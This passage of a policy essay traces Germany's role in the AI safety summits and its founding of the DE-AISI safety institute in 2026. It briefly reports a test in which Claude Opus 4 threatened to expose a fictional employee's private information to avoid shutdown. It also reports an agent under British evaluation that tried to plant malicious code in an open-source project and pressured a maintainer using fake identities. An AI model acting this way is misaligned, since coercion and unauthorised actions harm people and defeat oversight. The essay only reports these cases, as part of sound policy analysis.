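Several other replies gave just as little detail. The AfD asked which positions Germany had taken at the summit, how the government had arrived at them and whether they differed from the declaration. The government replied in general terms that Germany stresses the opportunities of AI and supports international rules to reduce the risks. When the AfD asked how the EU's positions compared with Germany's, the government linked to a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, but did not compare them.

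The government also declined to comment on a reported remark by China's vice-minister for science, Wu Zhaohui, that AI was unsafe, inexplicable and lacking in transparency. This was a little odd, because the Bletchley Declaration expresses concern about the safety of frontier models. The government may not have wanted to be seen agreeing with a Chinese official. The government said it had no information on whether foreign AI providers contacted German authorities before entering the market.

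The AfD asked whether the declaration's acceptance of different national approaches meant giving up on worldwide regulation. The government said no and pointed to its support for the UN's advisory body on AI.

### Did Germany demand compulsory safety tests?

The missing answer about Germany's positions matters because the AfD's preamble, citing the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, said the government had "apparently" failed to win support for its demand for compulsory safety tests. On 15 November, however, Domscheit-Berg had asked whether the government, given the risks it had acknowledged at Bletchley, still opposed mandatory outside checks of high-risk AI systems before they went on the market. Christmann said that it did. She said this was the basic principle of the AI Act and she saw no need to change it.

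These two positions are compatible because they concern different systems. The AfD was writing about the models that companies had agreed at Bletchley to have tested. A UK government press release (2023) describes the agreement as covering external safety tests of "frontier AI models". The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" mainly by their purpose. Domscheit-Berg's example was software for job advertisements, which can be high-risk without using a frontier model. A government could require tests for the most powerful models and still let the makers of recruitment software check their own products.

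The alleged demand is harder to reconcile with Germany's position on foundation models. If Germany had called for compulsory tests for frontier models on 2 November, it would have been asking for more at an international summit than it was willing to accept in EU law two weeks later. Habeck and Wissing came from different parties, so one of them might have departed from the Brussels line at Bletchley, but the mismatch still makes the AfD's account less likely.

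The preamble is also not very reliable. According to the AfD, eight technology companies had signed the Bletchley Declaration, when in fact ten had backed the UK government's separate testing statement. Visser's *European conference + Digital product passport + AI tests*, a report on the testing agreement from the following day, mentions that Habeck took part but not that Germany made any demand, though it does report that von der Leyen wanted governments to set binding basic rules. Habeck may have said something similar in defence of the AI Act, which a journalist or the AfD then took as a call for compulsory tests. The evidence is too weak to treat such tests as Germany's position at Bletchley.

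Christmann's answer shows a difference from the British view. Rishi Sunak, the British Prime Minister, had said that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", but Germany was content for many makers of high-risk systems to assess their own products.

By September 2026 Germany's position on the most capable models was clear. That month it backed an international initiative calling for binding tests and independent checks, Ben (2026) reports in *KI unter Kontrolle*. Wadephul also wanted an obligation to report security flaws, according to n-tv, although President Trump had already rejected tighter regulation.

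### Little debate on Seoul and Paris

The Bundestag seems to have taken much less interest in the next two summits. No committee session or interpellation comparable to those on Bletchley has been found for either. The AI Act negotiations were over by the Seoul summit, so MPs no longer had a pending decision to link the summit to. During the Paris summit, MPs were in the last two weeks of an election campaign.

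Around the Paris summit, Scholz mainly called for more private investment in European AI. This continued the government's earlier emphasis on European developers, but it gives little indication of how he viewed the risks of frontier AI or whether he minded that safety had become a smaller part of the programme.

Five weeks after the summit, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht of the think tank Kira Center objected to Germany's neglect of safety. They argued that the United States and China were betting on large advances in AI, while Germany was "not even in the stadium". In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (2025), they concluded that the geopolitical situation made Germany's need for its own institute all the more urgent. German ministers had usually presented safety and competitiveness as goals to balance, but Fox and Leicht thought a country needed expertise in AI's risks if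 it wanted influence over the technology.

### How far the officials' accounts hold up

Some of what officials told the committee is consistent with other evidence. Habeck's remarks on arrival match Christmann's description of the position he took in the leaders' meeting. Brake's account is also fairly credible because he admitted that risks had dominated the summit despite his ministry's efforts, which was not the answer his FDP questioner was hoping for.

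Officials were less reliable when they gave Germany or Europe credit. Kluckert told the committee that Germany had initiated the Hiroshima Process in the G7, but the process began under Japan's presidency. When Mordhorst asked whether the summit would influence the AI Act, Christmann answered that the influence ran more in the other direction, because Europe had shown that such debates were necessary. But Britain already had an institute to announce while the EU was still discussing an office, and Visser hoped at the time this would push European lawmakers to finish the Act.

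Habeck's influence on the leaders' summary is harder to judge, because other governments may also have asked for an early mention of AI's opportunities, and the British hosts may have planned one anyway. Only earlier drafts of the summary or minutes of the leaders' meeting could show whether he changed the text.

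## What Germany did afterwards

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked in the Digital Committee whether Germany would found an AI safety institute like the British and American ones, or whether an existing German body could do the same work. Kluckert replied that the government planned no such institute, according to the Bundestag transcript, and she didn't name an existing body. Her answer didn't break the safety testing statement Germany had backed thirteen days earlier, which left investment in public testing to each government, but it shows that the government thought it had committed to little.

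The AfD asked again in writing. In January 2024 the German government replied that it was following the British and American plans but had its own approach of regulating and supervising AI through the AI Act. This answered only part of the question, because a law can oblige developers to assess their models, but a government still needs people who can run tests themselves and tell whether a developer's results are right. Under the final Act, the European Commission's AI Office, not a German authority, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

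In committee, the government was more open to hosting a summit. Kluckert said that every country had to contribute at some point and that Germany was a great place for conferences, though it had no concrete plans. In its more reserved written answer, the government said that South Korea and France had already offered to host the next meetings and that Germany would decide whether to attend once it was invited. When the AfD asked about a separate German conference, the government pointed to existing domestic events such as its own digital summit. There is no sign that this has changed, and no record of a German offer to host a later summit.

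### An expert for the safety report

Germany took part from the start in the expert panel that Yoshua Bengio chaired. The panel published its International AI Safety Report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) describes Antonio Krüger, the research centre's chief executive, as the German representative appointed by the federal government and one of the 96 experts involved.

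Krüger called the report a good and comprehensive survey. He considered faulty AI the greatest danger, because systems that don't work as intended could gradually influence society once they are part of everyday life. The report also covers criminal misuse and a possible loss of human control, which it describes as controversial. Krüger hoped for more reliable systems that combine learning from data with formally encoded knowledge. He wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and not rely on regulation alone. His view was close to what ministers had argued in 2023, and was to be expected from the head of a centre that develops such technology.

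It is unclear whether Krüger still represents Germany on the panel, because DFKI's account dates from January 2025. The government used the panel's work and later named the report as one of its sources on what general-purpose models can do. But a government can't learn much about an unreleased model from a survey of published research. For that it needs its own testers, or partners willing to share their results.

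### Outside the network of institutes

By March 2025 the international network planned in Seoul had been set up without Germany. Fox and Leicht wrote that Germany and Italy were the only signatories of the Seoul leaders' texts outside the network, and that Germany had originally been expected to join. Germany took part at most indirectly, through the AI Office, whose position in the network they considered awkward because it is a regulator. They also wrote that Germany had recommended in Seoul that countries set up institutes. The leaders had only supported work already under way, so Fox and Leicht's account makes Germany's failure to act look more like a broken promise than it was.

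Fox and Leicht argued for an institute largely because, without one, Germany had to hope that Britain or the United States would share security findings in time. The AI Office could not fill the gap, because it has no mandate for national security. They also argued that partners would share information only if somebody in the German government could judge it and act on it. This point is hard to dismiss, since it holds even if the partners are generous.

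The Kira Center entered its campaign in the Bundestag's lobby register that month, under the title *AI Security Institute* (2025). Leading AI researchers had also called for an institute in an open letter. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a different concept, by researchers from DFKI, the cybersecurity centre CISPA and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg. Kevin Baum of DFKI, one of the group, wanted a common roof linking science, industry, AI developers, standards bodies and the authorities, rather than simply another centre.

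The disagreement over the institute's scope continued after the government made its decision. DFKI researchers want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and health care, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the institute to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and sovereignty.

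### The answer of July 2025

The new government could have announced an institute in July 2025, when it answered 30 questions from the AfD about AI systems that act autonomously. The AfD cited a test in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown. The Bundesregierung (2025) said in Bundestag paper 21/968 that it had no further information about the test. It left the supervision of such models to the AI Act and the AI Office and planned no national rules. When asked about a central body to monitor self-modifying systems, it pointed to a draft law on the authorities that would enforce the Act.

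In the paper, the government also interpreted the Seoul texts as opening the planned network to research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as institutes. That is a fair reading, and also the one to expect from a government that did not feel obliged to found an institute. The government thought that non-binding texts such as the summit declarations could later contribute to binding rules, as the OECD's principles on AI had done.

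The German government provided about 9.4 million euros for interdisciplinary research on safe and ethical AI in 2023 and about 7.9 million in 2024. Five university AI centres, which do some research of this kind, received another 50 million a year. These figures don't suggest much urgency after Seoul either, but the 2024 money was probably allocated before the summit, so the fall is weak evidence of how the government regarded it.

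In one reply, the government said it wanted to give the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems. In December 2025 the BSI took part in an international meeting in Seoul on common AI safety standards, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Germany could therefore join some of the technical talks before it had an institute, but this does not show that it had joined the network.

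### The decision of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to found DE-AISI, modelled on the British institute. Merz chairs the council, which his coalition had set up the year before to respond to crises and threats. DPA's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the institute was to bring together German expertise on the abilities and dangers of AI models, work with similar bodies abroad and promote common international standards. Wildberger said the next day that it should have "top expertise from world-leading experts", test new models quickly and advise the government.

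DE-AISI started as a virtual institution built on the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which also enforces much of the AI Act in Germany. A Digital Ministry spokesperson said in early August that this core was already working. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government formally announced the institute on 31 August and chose Berlin as its seat. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (dpa-AFX, 2026) notes that there was no photo opportunity or ceremony.

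In this first phase, the BSI covers security, mainly against cyberattacks, and the BNetzA covers safety more broadly. According to the business site Invest in Berlin, they are examining what leading models can do in cyberspace and, increasingly, whether people could lose control of powerful systems. The institute is also meant to assess the opportunities of AI and share security findings with companies and civil society. It has no regulatory powers.

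The Digital Ministry plans to expand the institute's subjects and capacity in a second phase, but has not fully defined the new mandate. The institute's later location also appears to be undecided. Saarland wants it in Saarbrücken and offered to pay its rent for a time, while Bavaria campaigned for Munich.

### Money, legal form and access to models

No public figures for DE-AISI's staff or budget are known, only proposals. Pralle and colleagues found that most proposals ranged from 60 million to at least 75 million euros a year, roughly what Britain spends. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* proposes at least 100 million over the first two years and 75 million a year after that, but says the government should release the money only as the institute recruits leading experts. The British institute employs more than 250 people, and a German one that relied on whatever staff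 two agencies could spare would be a much weaker partner.

In July 2026 the government told the Bundestag that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal form. Bitkom and Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, as Fox and Leicht had in 2025. This is mainly because federal rules generally bar publicly funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

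SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a limited company (GmbH) with its own law, which lets it decide on higher pay where there are compelling reasons and manage 30 per cent of its annual federal funding flexibly across financial years. As Pralle and colleagues acknowledge, these freedoms come from the law, not the company form. Founding a GmbH without such a law would therefore leave the pay problem largely unsolved.

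Access to models may be harder to secure than money. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, the German government at first had no access to it, though by June the BSI was in contact with the company. No agreement letting DE-AISI test unreleased models is publicly known. Developers grant such access voluntarily, and the link with the BNetzA could discourage them. A company might worry that the agency would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to take enforcement action.

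Pralle and colleagues suggest sharing only general findings with the BSI and the BNetzA, without confidential details about individual developers. This would make sense for an independent institute but is difficult to arrange while the institute is built on those two agencies.

Wählisch raises the separate question of what happens after the institute finds something dangerous. The British institute can't compel a company to delay a release or improve its safeguards, and Germany has not settled which authority would act on a warning from DE-AISI. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 an AI agent under evaluation at the British institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it.

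### The Seoul promise or the Mythos alarm

Bitkom writes in its position paper that Germany committed itself in Seoul to supporting the creation of AI safety institutes, and that the government planned to honour that commitment with DE-AISI. Pralle and colleagues also write that the decision to create DE-AISI implements the Seoul Statement of Intent. But Bitkom opens its paper with Mythos, whose new cyber abilities it treats as a vivid demonstration that Germany was unprepared.

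Anthropic had warned that its model Mythos could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and delayed the model's release. According to Wählisch, the idea of a German AI safety institute gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers might use Mythos against the country's financial system. In its lobby register entry *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), the KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, called for an institute to prepare the country for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

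The government's reported reasons were closer to the Mythos explanation. According to The Daily Tribune's *Germany to create AI safety agency*, the decision followed a National Security Council assessment of what frontier models meant for German cybersecurity. DPA mentioned Mythos as an example of the models Wildberger wanted the institute to test, but DPA was paraphrasing him and may have added the name itself. When the institute opened, Wildberger said Germany needed a body that could keep pace with the technology, and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said AI had to remain controllable. None of these reported statements gives the Seoul commitment as the reason.

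The timing also suggests that Mythos prompted the decision. The government went two years after the Seoul texts without creating a German institute, then decided on one within months of the alarm over Mythos and gave half of the initial work to its cybersecurity authority. Still, Mythos is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kira had been campaigning since March 2025, so officials already had a detailed proposal. Merz's government had also created the two bodies that mattered most, a separate Digital Ministry and the National Security Council. Germany was also falling behind its partners. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision, saying that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

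A comparison with other countries doesn't establish that the Seoul summit was the cause either. Bitkom lists nine countries that already had an institute, and eight of them had agreed to the non-binding Seoul Declaration. Two of those eight, Britain and the United States, had announced their institutes six months before the declaration existed. The ninth country, China, joined none of the Seoul texts. Italy agreed to the declaration but is not on the list.

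The summits could have helped indirectly, by making the British institute well known and giving governments a network to join. Germany would then have had a model to copy once it was worried enough to want its own institute, though it could have copied that model without signing anything in Seoul.
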